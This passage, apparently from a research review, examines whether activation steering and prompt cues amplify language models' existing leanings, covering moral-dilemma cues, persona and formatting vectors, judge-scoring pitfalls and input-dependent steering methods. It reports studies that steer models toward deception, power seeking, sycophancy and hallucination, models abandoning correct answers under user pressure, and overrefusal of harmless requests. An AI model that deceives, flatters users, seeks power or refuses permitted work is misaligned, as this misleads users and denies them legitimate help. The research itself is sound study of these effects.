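In the life-saving dilemmas, the model had no significant baseline preference in 135 combinations of model, reasoning setting, type of group and cue. In 60 of them, or 44%, it was still significantly easier to push one way than the other. If opposite cues always had equal effects, about 5% would show a significant difference by chance. The figure was 43% after a correction for multiple tests. It was 44% when the researchers kept only cases whose baseline was reliably between 45% and 55%, so undetected preferences probably don't explain it. On BBQ the figure was 39%, from only 28 cases, and on DailyDilemmas it was 9%.

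Without an identity cue, Grok showed no significant preference between saving men and women. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women 99% of the time. Testing only its baseline behaviour would have made Grok seem impartial, because this strong bias appears only when the prompt tells it that it is female.

In another pilot, GPT-5.2 chose which patients to treat first after a disaster. Without a cue, it chose those arriving on foot from a bus station 47% of the time and those arriving by private ambulance from a residential community 53% of the time. When told in the prompt that the chief of emergency medicine preferred the bus-station patients, the model chose them 81% of the time. When told that the chief preferred the ambulance patients, it chose the bus-station patients even more often, 88% of the time.

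These asymmetries count against the weak form as a full explanation, since it predicts none where the model has no preference. But a model can be neutral on average without being neutral on each comparison. Suppose its log-odds for group B are −1 on 68% of comparisons and 5 on the rest, which gives B half of all choices. Adding 2 to the log-odds on every comparison raises B's share to 82%, while subtracting 2 lowers it only to 34%. Measured in log-odds, the asymmetry in B's overall share is 0.8, even though every comparison moved by the same amount. This may have happened in the experiment, because the models usually saved the larger group. A model that always saves the larger group looks neutral between young and old on average, but has a firm preference in nearly every comparison.

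### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning made models save the larger group in 97% of comparisons, up from 82%. It also weakened their preferences between kinds of people, lowering the average share of choices that went to the preferred group from 67% to 55%. With reasoning, cues had less effect overall and asymmetries shrank. The average size of the asymmetry fell from 1.00 to 0.65 in models with a built-in reasoning setting, and from 2.64 to 0.72 in Llama, which the researchers told to think step by step.

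To check whether responses had become more even or only smaller, Blandfort and colleagues divided each asymmetry by the total response in both directions, |s(A)| + |s(B)|. This ratio hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.57 for the models with a reasoning setting and from 0.66 to 0.72 for Llama. If preferences caused the asymmetry, weaker preferences should have made responses more even. However, random error affects the ratio more when responses are small, so it could have hidden some shift toward more even responses.

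Reasoning also changed how well different cues worked. The combined effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and assigned identities fell by 65%, while the effect of worked examples more than tripled. The models' written reasoning often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule. Grok's reasoning identified that the examples favoured right-handed people, then searched for a reason why those lives might be worth more. On BBQ, the effect of worked examples also more than tripled, and reasoning raised average steerability for three of the four models tested with and without it.

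### Cues that backfire

The strong form predicts that cues against a model's preference will strengthen that preference. In the life-saving dilemmas, this happened in 43 of the 165 cases (26%) where such a cue had a significant effect. In the rest, the cue worked as intended. Cues toward the preferred group backfired half as often, in 13% of significant cases, which is about the same rate as for models without a clear preference. Pooling the comparisons can't explain the backfires, because if every comparison moved toward a group, its overall share would rise too.

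The backfires were also concentrated in a few models. The percentages for each model imply that GPT-5.2, Grok and Llama, all without reasoning, produced 59 of the 84 backfires. DeepSeek with reasoning produced none.

The weak-evidence cue comes closest to the strong form. In models without reasoning, it tended to push the model toward the group the model already preferred, whichever group the cue named. GPT-5.2 did the same when the user stated a preference about age. With all ten other wordings of that preference that the researchers tried, asking GPT-5.2 to favour the old made it choose the young more often than it had without a cue. Grok's small reversal was less stable. With one wording, Grok chose the young less often, as the user had asked, with the share falling from 90% to 73%.

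Another possible explanation for these reversals is that models overcorrect when they see a cue as morally suspect. Blandfort and colleagues suggest this, and the models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination. Overcorrection would depend on what the cue asked for, and it could also turn a model against its own preference, as in the visa example.

Part of the effect may come from just mentioning a group. The researchers replaced the weak-evidence cue with an irrelevant remark about having recently heard something about the group. The remark changed Llama's choices by an average of 1.52 in log-odds, compared with 1.96 for the original cue. They report only the size of these changes, not their direction, so it isn't clear whether the remark strengthened existing preferences. Added text can also weaken a preference. A false sum at the end of the prompt reduced GPT-5.2's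 preference for saving the poor by about 11 percentage points.

The results from DailyDilemmas come closest to a direct test of the strong form, because they sort individual questions by the model's initial choice. When a cue favoured the value behind the option a model had rejected, the model switched to that option 24.7% of the time. It switched away from its initial choice only 3.8% of the time when the cue favoured the value behind that choice. Cues on this task therefore often overcame a conflicting preference, whereas under the strong form they would have reinforced it. But switches can't test the weak form, because a model that already chose the favoured option can't switch to it, however much that option's log-odds rise.

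Sycophancy experiments also show that text in the prompt can change a model's initial answer rather than reinforce it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's initial answer. The model was initially right on half the questions, and the claim was right on the other half. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. When a more credible source made the claim, the rates were 98% and 27%. But Shapira and colleagues didn't test claims that agreed with the initial answer, so their results can't show whether the same claim would have moved a model further if the model had already agreed with it.

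## Steering in free-form answers and personas

When a model writes a whole reply, researchers can't measure its propensity from the logits of two answer letters, so most ask a second language model, the judge, to score how strongly the reply shows a trait. Many don't report scores for the same prompts without steering. Unlike the multiple-choice experiments, none of the studies below sorts prompts by the model's initial inclination. Their results are therefore better evidence of which behaviours steering can produce than of whether it strengthens what the model was already inclined to do.

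### Fifty behaviours and a claim about latent tendencies

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, ranging from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie. They built each vector from prompts that encouraged the behaviour and prompts for its opposite or for neutral text. GPT-4.1 scored every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. For comparison, they gave the unsteered model a short prompt telling it who to be. The table shows the average trait scores.

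| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering beat prompting by the widest margins on hallucination (making things up), power seeking and sycophancy, with a margin of more than 60 points on hallucination. Roles such as doctor or Marie Curie scored 40 to 60 points lower with steering than with a prompt. Bas and Novak conclude that steering easily amplifies the model's latent dispositions, including dangerous ones, but can't supply knowledge that the context hasn't already activated.

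This would be the weak form of the claim, applied to whole behaviours, if a latent disposition is one the model already leans toward. But a gain over prompting doesn't show how much steering changed the unsteered model's behaviour. Suppose unsteered replies score 10 for hallucination, prompted ones 15 and steered ones 75. Steering beats prompting by 60 points, although the model had almost no tendency for steering to amplify. The margin would also be 60 if unsteered replies scored 70 and the prompt lowered this to 15, for instance because the model refused to play a liar. Then steering would have added only 5 points to a strong tendency. Bas and Novak give no scores for replies with neither a vector nor a persona prompt, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

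Bas and Novak found that steering misalignment behaviours gained only 1.9 points over prompting on average, which doesn't suggest that misalignment is easy to amplify in general. The paper names about eight such behaviours, so if hallucination gained 60 points against the same baseline, the others must have scored about 6 points worse on average with steering than with prompting. The categories ranked differently when Bas and Novak searched over steering strengths. Persona archetypes and formatting styles reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner.

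Incoherent text may explain part of the result for hallucination. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted replies, and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 80. The relevance score penalised hallucinations, so the rise in the hallucination score and the fall in the relevance score may partly measure the same thing. If a reply contained invented details only because the model had become incoherent, it would still count as a success for the vector.

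*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared steering with prompting at fixed levels of coherence, averaging the scores for three traits: evil, sycophantic and hallucinating. It used the same general recipe for vectors as Bas and Novak, and their model among others. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting scored 95.7, while the standard vector scored 49.8 at the strength where its coherence was 80 and 30.2 at the strength where it was as coherent as prompting. On Qwen2.5-7B, the standard vector narrowly beat prompting at a coherence of 80, by 74.8 to 71.6, but scored only 34.8 when both were equally coherent. So Bas and Novak probably found an advantage for steering on misalignment partly because their prompts were weak and they tolerated incoherent replies. Steering can still produce the traits, since vectors that Heyman and Vandeputte trained and added at every layer scored above 90 on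 Llama while being as coherent as prompting.

### Emotions started lower and rose further

Unsteered scores exist for some other behaviours. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and neuroticism, and basic emotions, such as anger. They used several kinds of vector, including the ordinary average-difference vector. For each concept, they report the best trait score among the strengths that kept fluency and attention to the prompt above 85 out of 100.

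| Model | Personality, unsteered | Personality, average difference | Emotions, unsteered | Emotions, average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9 | 75.2 | 16.5 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7 | 77.2 | 19.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.7 | 77.2 | 23.2 | 78.9 |

Steering raised scores for emotions by 42 to 56 points and for personality by 8 to 17, though personality should have gained more if steering worked best on what a model already does. Personality had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the difference. On Llama, steering covered half of the distance to a perfect score for emotions but only a quarter for personality, and the gap was similar on the other two models.

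This is evidence against a simple rule that behaviours with high starting scores are the easiest to amplify, but it doesn't support the opposite rule either. On AxBench, a benchmark of specific topics and concepts scored from 0 to 2, Qwen3-8B started at 0.15 and reached only 0.41 with the same kind of vector. Steering may also have been stronger for emotions than for personality traits, because Xenos and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept. The averages also combine different traits and prompts, so testing the weak form would require scores for individual prompts, with one vector and one strength.

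### Adding a vector to a prompt that already asks

A cleaner comparison keeps the task the same and changes only whether the prompt asks for the behaviour. The request raises the model's predisposition, and researchers can measure how much the vector adds with and without the request. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* for formatting rules, such as writing in lower case or as JSON. They built each vector from the difference between activations with and without the instruction, and checked the replies with a script instead of a judge.

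Without written instructions, the four models met the formatting rules about 10% of the time by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. With written instructions, they complied 60% to 90% of the time before steering. Steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four, but the improvement was statistically significant only for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model.

This looks like steering helping less where the model already leans toward the behaviour, but the method makes that likely by design. Stolfo and colleagues don't add a fixed amount. With u for the steering direction and h for the current activation, they add c·u, where

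c = z̄ − h·u,

and z̄ is the average component along u on prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 10, a prompt at 2 receives a push of 8, while a prompt at 9 receives a push of 1 and one at 11 moves back by 1. All three end at 10. This is an early case of steering that varies with the input, and it evens out existing leans along u rather than extending them.

Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the test with a constant vector, which gives a fairer comparison. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the formatting rule before and after steering. The log-odds are calculated from those percentages.

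| Model | No instruction in the prompt | Instruction in the prompt | Log-odds gain without instruction | Log-odds gain with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 → 11.6 | 72.5 → 78.9 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 → 10.7 | 66.8 → 74.2 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 → 19.0 | 61.8 → 77.6 | 1.17 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 → 13.4 | 85.7 → 91.5 | 0.18 | 0.59 |

In three of the four models, the vector did little by itself but added 6 to 7 points once the prompt asked for the format, as the weak form predicts. In Mistral, the vector added slightly more points with the instruction than without it, but less in log-odds. The pattern in the other three is more striking because Heyman and Vandeputte trained the vector only on prompts without the instruction. Adding the vector lowered coherence by 0.5 to 4.2 points compared with the written instruction alone.

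A uniform shift could still produce these numbers, because a script that only passes or fails each reply misses small shifts toward the target. Suppose that without the instruction, 10% of replies fit the format by accident, and the log-odds of a correctly formatted reply are −8 on each of the other prompts. Adding 2 to those log-odds raises overall compliance by about 0.2 percentage points. If the instruction raises the log-odds to 1 on every prompt, adding 2 raises compliance from 73% to 95%. The vector would seem to work only in combination with the instruction, even though it shifted the log-odds equally on every prompt. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need the log-probability of a correctly formatted reply on each prompt, before and after steering.

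Steering also reinforced requests for brevity. Stolfo and colleagues asked Phi-3 to answer within limits of one to five sentences and added a conciseness vector with a fixed weight. The model kept to each limit more often with the vector. Length is a useful behaviour to study because it is easy to measure and, unlike a judge's score, has no ceiling. But the test measured how often the model met the limit, so it can't show whether the vector shortened replies more when the prompt asked for brevity.

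One of their vectors, built from instructions not to use a certain word, was meant to suppress that word but made it more likely. An instruction to avoid a word still mentions it, and the vector apparently captured the mention rather than the prohibition. So the reversal came from what the vector contained, and the model need not have been inclined to use the word beforehand. Subtracting a vector built from instructions to include the word worked much better.

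Goodfire's Auto Steer tool turned a short request into edits of a model's internal features. A small test in January 2025 also combined this steering with prompting. It used two Llama models and ten goals, such as being funny or professional, with 30 prompts for each goal. Adding Auto Steer to a written request changed behaviour the most, but made the replies less coherent than they were with the request alone.

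For each goal, five of the prompts suited the behaviour and five made it difficult. Comparing the two groups would have come close to testing the claim, but the published results don't separate them. If the weak form is true, Auto Steer should have improved more on unsteered replies for the favourable prompts. If the strong form is true, it should have moved replies to the difficult prompts away from the goal. The five-point scale would have made the comparison harder to interpret, because 3 meant no change from the model's normal behaviour and 5 meant full success. If a prompt already produced a funny reply without steering, a similar steered reply could have received either score.

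### Styles that match a model's habits

More recently, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested a wider range of writing styles in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, using 36 vectors on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each vector, they chose the layer and strength with the highest trait score among those with average coherence of at least 75. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, words in capitals, formal tone and informal tone were among the ten best in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional sentences were among the ten worst. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the successful styles resemble the models' usual output and affect the whole text, while the unsuccessful ones are unconventional or affect only parts of it.

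The first part of this explanation is the weak form, but the data barely support it. Formal and informal tone both ranked high, and a model can't be inclined toward both on the same prompt. The ranking also uses the trait score after steering rather than the change in that score. If a model already puts bullet points in most of its replies, a bullet point vector that had no effect would still rank near the top.

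Their second experiment is more relevant to the question because it applied the same vectors to different tasks. They tuned the vectors on short general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and then used them for summaries and emails. Many traits were weaker in these tasks, especially in summaries. Writing in the second person transferred badly in both models, while the style of a tweet became much stronger. Subbiah and colleagues think it may be unnatural for models to put a distinctive style into an impersonal text such as a summary. If so, a vector's effect would depend on how well the style suits the prompt.

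The missing unsteered scores matter here too, because a summary is already short, like a tweet, and may have scored higher on that trait before any steering. Subbiah and colleagues also conclude that the results depend heavily on the choice of judge and on the task.

### A more emphatic reply

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between the system prompt and the user, which Llama 3.1 8B usually resolves in the user's favour. They built a vector that pointed toward obeying the system prompt and applied it with a multiplier of −5 to push the model toward the user instead. In one case they describe, the steered model followed the user more emphatically. The system prompt called for plain English, but the user asked for JSON. The unsteered model wrote a JSON object with a single entry, while the steered model wrote a more elaborate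 one with nested entries.

This example is a single reply that the researchers chose as an illustration, and they don't say how often it happened. The user had asked for only a JSON object, but the steered reply began with a sentence introducing it, so it arguably followed the request less well. Because steering pushed the model in the direction it already leaned, a uniform shift would have had the same effect.

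Their averages are more informative. A multiplier of 7 raised the share of usable replies that obeyed the system prompt from 13% to 53% across four kinds of conflict. It made the model write plain English against the user's wishes in 85% of usable replies, but almost never made it write JSON against them. This difference fits the weak form, since models normally answer in prose. It might also arise because a single misplaced character can make JSON invalid, while prose with small errors still counts as prose.

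### What scoring does to a measure of amplification

A judge can rank methods correctly and still detect amplification poorly. Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 AxBench replies from five methods, including no steering, and the people ranked the methods in the same order as the judge did. But the judge's scores differed from people's on some criteria and were lower for fluency. Comparing gains between prompts also requires a rise from 20 to 30 to mean as much as a rise from 70 to 80, and nobody has shown this for judges' scores. Bas and Novak add that a judge may give higher scores to exaggerated replies. If a mildly sycophantic reply becomes a caricature, its score could rise by more than its behaviour changed.

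A ceiling on judge scores can hide amplification of strong tendencies, as it does with probabilities. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't solve this, because a judge's score isn't a probability and applying the log-odds formula to it has no theoretical justification.

Answer length can also create apparent amplification, even on the log-odds scale. Suppose a judge counts a trait as present if at least one of an answer's 20 sentences shows it, the sentences are independent, and steering adds exactly 1 to each sentence's log-odds of showing the trait.

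| Chance per sentence, before | Chance per sentence, after | Chance per reply, before | Chance per reply, after | Gain in log-odds for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2.7% | 18% | 42% | 1.2 |
| 10.0% | 23.2% | 88% | 99.5% | 3.3 |

Steering pushes each sentence by the same amount, but the trait increases much more in replies where it was already common. A researcher who saw only the scores for whole replies would report the weak form.

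Steering can also change the number of sentences in a reply. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lengthened replies from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens when it steered strongly toward compassion, though not toward honesty. In the example above, going from 20 sentences to 55 would raise the chance in the first row from 18% to 42%, even if each sentence were no more likely to show the trait. For traits that can be counted, such as rhetorical questions, comparing how many sentences per hundred show the trait would avoid this problem. That measure is less useful for a trait like deception, which may be spread across a whole reply.

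Automatic checks have these problems too. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered a model to write in the present tense, one reply switched to the future tense instead. Their script, which checked for past-tense verbs, counted the reply as a success because it had few of them. Under another setting, the model seemed to follow the system prompt 27.6% of the time, but 98.3% of its replies were repetition loops.

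They dealt with this by counting only usable replies, which is sensible for judging a method but can distort a comparison between prompts. If steering against the model's lean ruins half of 100 replies, and 30 of the remaining 50 show the wanted behaviour, the success rate is 60% among usable replies but 30% overall. If steering with the lean ruins only 10 replies, and 54 of the remaining 90 show the behaviour, the rate among usable replies is still 60%, but the overall rate is 54%. Counting only usable replies would hide how much worse steering does on prompts where it goes against the model's lean. Reporting both rates, along with the share of broken replies in each group, would reveal the difference.

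Combined scores can similarly hide a large increase in the steered behaviour. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of separate ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance. If the concept rating triples from 0.5 to 1.5 while the other two each fall from 2 to 1, the combined score rises only from 1.0 to about 1.1.

In free-form writing, a model's predisposition can also change as it writes, because each steered sentence becomes part of the text it continues. Even a uniform push at each step could therefore have a growing effect. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward five concepts over 20-turn conversations. With their own vector, which filters out features shared with other concepts, the proportion of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%. That rise is too small and too close to 100% to establish that the effect accumulates. With the ordinary average-difference vector,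 the proportion of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, as the model built on its own steered text by becoming more repetitive and got caught in loops.

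## What follows when the likely prompts are known

An operator who knows roughly what people will ask can measure the model's predisposition on those prompts before steering it. Experiments have given conflicting results about which prompts steering helps, and the answer seems to vary with the model, the vector and the strength. The operator of a general-purpose chatbot therefore has to guess at much of this. A system with a narrow job receives a much smaller range of prompts, so its operator can test a particular vector on a representative sample and find out where it helps, does nothing or backfires.

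### An example with 1,000 prompts

Suppose a pharmacy's assistant should tell customers to check with a pharmacist before they combine products. It receives 1,000 questions a day. The model gives this advice with probability 0.8 on the 800 questions about prescription drugs and with probability 0.2 on the 200 about herbal supplements. The pharmacy steers the model toward the advice, and the effect happens to follow the sharpening rule, which squares the probabilities of giving and omitting the advice and rescales them to sum to 1.

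On a drug question, the squared probabilities are 0.64 and 0.04, so the probability of the advice rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. On a supplement question, the squares are reversed, so the probability falls to about 0.06. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a uniform shift that adds 1.39 to the log-odds on every question.

| | Unsteered | Sharpening | Uniform shift |
|---|---|---|---|
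| Drug questions | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Supplement questions | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Average with 800 drug and 200 supplement questions | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Average with 200 drug and 800 supplement questions | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

Sharpening raises the average from 0.68 to 0.76 but makes the results on the 200 supplement questions worse. The pharmacy wants amplification on the drug questions, because it makes a good default more dependable. If answers are independent, the chance that a customer with five drug questions gets the advice every time rises from 33% to 74%. But amplification also entrenches the bad default on supplement questions, so the chance that a customer with five of those gets the advice at least once falls from 67% to 26%.

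If the pharmacy then advertises its supplements and the mix of questions reverses, the same steering lowers the average from 0.32 to 0.24. In this example, steering raises the average when more than half the questions are about drugs, but that threshold depends on the starting probabilities. If they were 0.95 for drug questions and 0.40 for supplement questions, squaring the odds would give 0.997 and 0.31, and steering would raise the average only if more than about two-thirds of the questions were about drugs.

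Sharpening and the uniform shift have exactly the same effect on the drug questions. A pharmacy that tested its vector only on those questions, the most common kind, couldn't tell which of the two it had until more people asked about supplements.

The average can also improve because steering drives people away. If half the customers with supplement questions stopped using the assistant, the average under sharpening would rise from 0.76 to 0.84 without any answer getting better. Reporting the results and the number of questions for each group would show this.

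Knowing the model's leanings also lets the pharmacy steer only some questions. Steering only the drug questions would give an average of 0.79. Also steering away from the advice on supplement questions, which under this rule means taking square roots, would raise their probability from 0.20 to 0.33 and the average to 0.82. However, steering away can only move a probability closer to 0.5, so it could never make the advice more likely than not on those questions. If the model is strongly inclined to leave the advice out, the pharmacy needs another remedy, such as a fixed notice on every answer about supplements. The pharmacy would also have to recognise the two kinds of question. If it misclassified 10% of each kind and steered only the questions it classified as drug questions, the average would be 0.78, still slightly better than steering everything.

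### Testing a vector on expected prompts

An operator could test for these problems before deployment as follows.

1. **Sample the expected prompts.** The sample should include the system prompt and any earlier conversation, since vectors don't always transfer between prompts. It should also cover each known group separately. A random sample of 100 questions to the pharmacy would contain only about 20 about supplements. With one answer to each question before steering and one after, a fall from 0.20 to 0.06 would be less than 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 200 supplement questions it would be more than four.
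2. **Record the unsteered propensity on each prompt.** For two-answer questions this is the log-odds, averaged over answer orders. For free-form replies, the operator can generate several per prompt and count how many show the behaviour. It is best to sort the prompts using one batch of replies and take the baseline from another, so that a lucky first batch doesn't make steering look harmful.
3. **Find a usable range of strengths.** Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest multiplier that doesn't make the output break down, for instance by repeating a few tokens or ignoring the prompt. Within that range, they would choose the multiplier that produces the most of the target concept while keeping the loss of quality below a set limit. An operator concerned about amplification should check that limit in each group of prompts as well as overall.
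4. **Steer both ways at several strengths.** Small multipliers matter because weak and strong steering may have different effects. Steering both ways can also reveal an asymmetry on prompts where the model looks neutral. A random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect any disturbance would have produced.
5. **Report the results by initial lean.** The most useful plot shows the change in log-odds against the unsteered log-odds, with a separate count of broken replies.
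6. **Repeat the test on unexpected prompts.** These might include other topics, other languages, very long conversations and deliberate attempts at misuse.

The plot in the fifth step may show a roughly straight line. If the change is λ(a + k·m₀), where m₀ is the unsteered log-odds and k is positive, steering has no effect at m₀ = −a/k and reduces the behaviour below it. With a = 1 and k = 0.5, this threshold is −2, which corresponds to an unsteered probability of about 0.12. An operator could then predict the effect on a new prompt from its unsteered log-odds alone. The prediction would hold only for that vector and model and for similar prompts, because the relation between predisposition and steerability may change sign between datasets.

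With separate results for each group, the pharmacy can also recalculate the steered average for any mix of questions without running the model again. If a share q of the questions are about drugs, the average is 0.94q + 0.06(1 − q). This works only while the questions within each group stay much the same, so new supplements or a new kind of customer would require a new sample.

### Varying the strength with the input

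Several methods are designed to set a suitable steering strength for each input automatically. Most estimate from the activations whether the model already shows the wanted behaviour, and steer less if it does. This can prevent amplification only if steering works in the right direction on the prompts that are steered most.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe one such method, DSAS, which can be added to almost any existing way of steering. For each token, a classifier produces a number h between 0 and 1 that estimates how much the activation resembles those from unwanted text. The method then mixes the original activation t with its steered version T(t):

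t′ = (1 − h)·t + h·T(t).

If T adds λv, this is the same as adding hλv, so h scales the multiplier separately for each token. To reduce toxic language, the researchers trained a classifier for each layer on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They first compressed the activations to five dimensions to make the classifier less likely to fit noise.

They then measured toxicity on prompts designed to provoke it. For each method they chose the steering strength that reduced toxicity most without making the model more than 5% worse at predicting Wikipedia text (measured by perplexity) or more than 3% worse on a test of general knowledge. The table shows toxicity in percent, with contrastive activation addition as the underlying method.

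| Model | Unsteered | Same strength for every token | Strength set by DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

DSAS lowered toxicity further in all three models. It hardly disturbs harmless text, so an operator can steer harder before reaching the limits on quality. In one example, the researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. The model drifted into computer code under ordinary steering but continued the story under DSAS, even at twice the strength. DSAS wasn't always the best choice, though. On the larger Qwen model, an older method called CAST, which turns steering on or off depending on the input, lowered toxicity to 11.1%, compared with 12.8% and 13.8% when DSAS was combined with each of two other ways of steering.

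DSAS steers most strongly on prompts where the model leans toward the unwanted behaviour. In the weak form of amplification, steering achieves less on these prompts, so the extra strength would help make up the difference. In the strong form, steering backfires on them, so DSAS would steer most strongly where steering does the most harm. Toxicity fell a great deal on average, so steering probably worked as intended on most of the test prompts, but it could still have increased toxicity on some.

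#### Leaving some tokens unsteered

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tried a simpler rule on summaries of chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. The rule leaves a token unsteered if its activation is already past the average positive training example on the line running from the average negative example to the average positive one. Otherwise, it steers the token at full strength.

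On Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to text quality but also weakened control. For all three kinds of text, the effect on readability was 0.18 to 0.41 smaller than when steering every token. Control of sentiment was unchanged for chat messages and weaker for the other two. Most of these differences are no larger than their reported spread, so the trade-off is only roughly established.

If the weak form is true, we should expect some loss of control, because the rule doesn't steer the tokens where steering would have the most effect. But the loss could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the rule steers fewer tokens. To separate the two, one could leave the same number of randomly chosen tokens unsteered and see whether control weakens as much.

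#### Learning the strength from a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte set the strength by imitating a written instruction. They compared a model's activations on the same reply with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, and found that the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Their method therefore learns a strength for each token from its activation h,

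strength = max(0, w·h + b),

and multiplies the steering vector by it. They trained w, b and the vector together, either to reproduce the activations under a successful instruction or to make the model's reply to that instruction more likely.

For steering personality traits at a single layer, learned strengths chosen token by token worked better than a constant strength in all three models. At a coherence of 80 out of 100, learned strengths raised the trait score from 79 to 91 in Llama 3.2 3B, from 89 to 99 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 72 to 83 in Qwen2.5-7B. For steering at every layer, a constant strength did almost as well.

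Their test on formatting rules is more relevant to amplification. Steering with a constant vector helped three of the four models more when the prompt already contained the instruction, as the weak form predicts. But with learned strengths at a single layer, all four models gained more in log-odds when the prompt didn't contain the instruction. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the rule before and after steering.

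| Model | No instruction in the prompt | Instruction in the prompt | Log-odds gain without instruction | Log-odds gain with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 → 62.8 | 72.5 → 89.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 → 54.9 | 66.8 → 83.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 → 62.7 | 61.8 → 85.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 → 66.1 | 85.7 → 93.1 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

These log-odds are rough because they come from averages over many prompts. But the reversal suggests that the apparent amplification under constant steering depended heavily on how the steering was spread over the tokens, not just on the models or the formatting rules. If a vector does little on prompts where the model is inclined against the intended behavior, an operator may be able to fix this by steering differently.

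#### Can later layers undo a constant push?

Heyman and Vandeputte also tracked how the effect of steering changes as it passes through the model. At each layer, they measured the distance between the steered activations and those produced by a written instruction, then divided it by the size of the instruction's own effect. A value of 1 means that the steered activations are as far from the instruction's as the unsteered ones are. When they steered Llama 3.2 3B for sycophancy at a single layer, the value rose above 1 at that layer but fell below 1 in later layers. Other traits and models showed similar trends. These results suggest that later layers can partly bring the model back to its default behaviour.

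If later layers do counteract a constant push, this would work against amplification, at least for pushes that put the activations somewhere unusual. However, the value could also fall even if later layers don't counteract the push. For example, if the push has size 3 and the instruction's effect has size 1 in the same direction, the value is |1 − 3|/1 = 2. If the instruction's effect grows to 4 by a later layer while the push stays at 3, the value falls to |4 − 3|/4 = 0.25. Measuring the size of the push at each layer would show which of these happens.

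#### Other rules

Other rules handle a model's lean differently. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes Dynamic Activation Composition, which makes a trial push at each step and steers weakly if the trial hardly changes the predicted next token. Steering is then strongest where the model responds most, so under the weak form it would widen the gap between favourable and unfavourable prompts. The size of the change also doesn't show whether it was in the intended direction. The paper's main proposal is to steer only the first few positions, starting with the last token of the prompt.

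*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected entries of the activation instead of adding a constant. Like doubling a component, this amplifies each entry's existing value, although the method can also shrink entries that work against the wanted behaviour.

Choosing a different direction for each input would address the strong form better than changing the strength, because a vector that points the wrong way does harm at any positive strength. *IDEEA* (2026) does this by grouping the training activations into clusters and calculating a direction for each. At inference, one version applies the nearest cluster's direction. If agreement and conflict questions fell into separate clusters, each kind could get its own vector, but the method doesn't sort its examples by the model's initial preference.

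Methods that respond to the input also need a way to handle inputs unlike their training data. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens steering when the activation already points toward the wanted behaviour and, separately, when the prompt looks unfamiliar compared with a reference set. If the prompt looks less familiar than everything in that set, it switches steering off. This is a sensible precaution for an operator who expects a narrow set of prompts, since the tests provide evidence only about prompts like those in the sample. It would not help with an unusual prompt whose activations look ordinary.

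### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Good results on expected prompts may be weak evidence of how a model will handle prompts that people use to misuse it. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied overrefusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five methods to steer four chat models to refuse less often, then checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. To preserve these refusals, they gave each method training examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. They also chose the steering strengths that most increased compliance with harmless requests relative to harmful ones.

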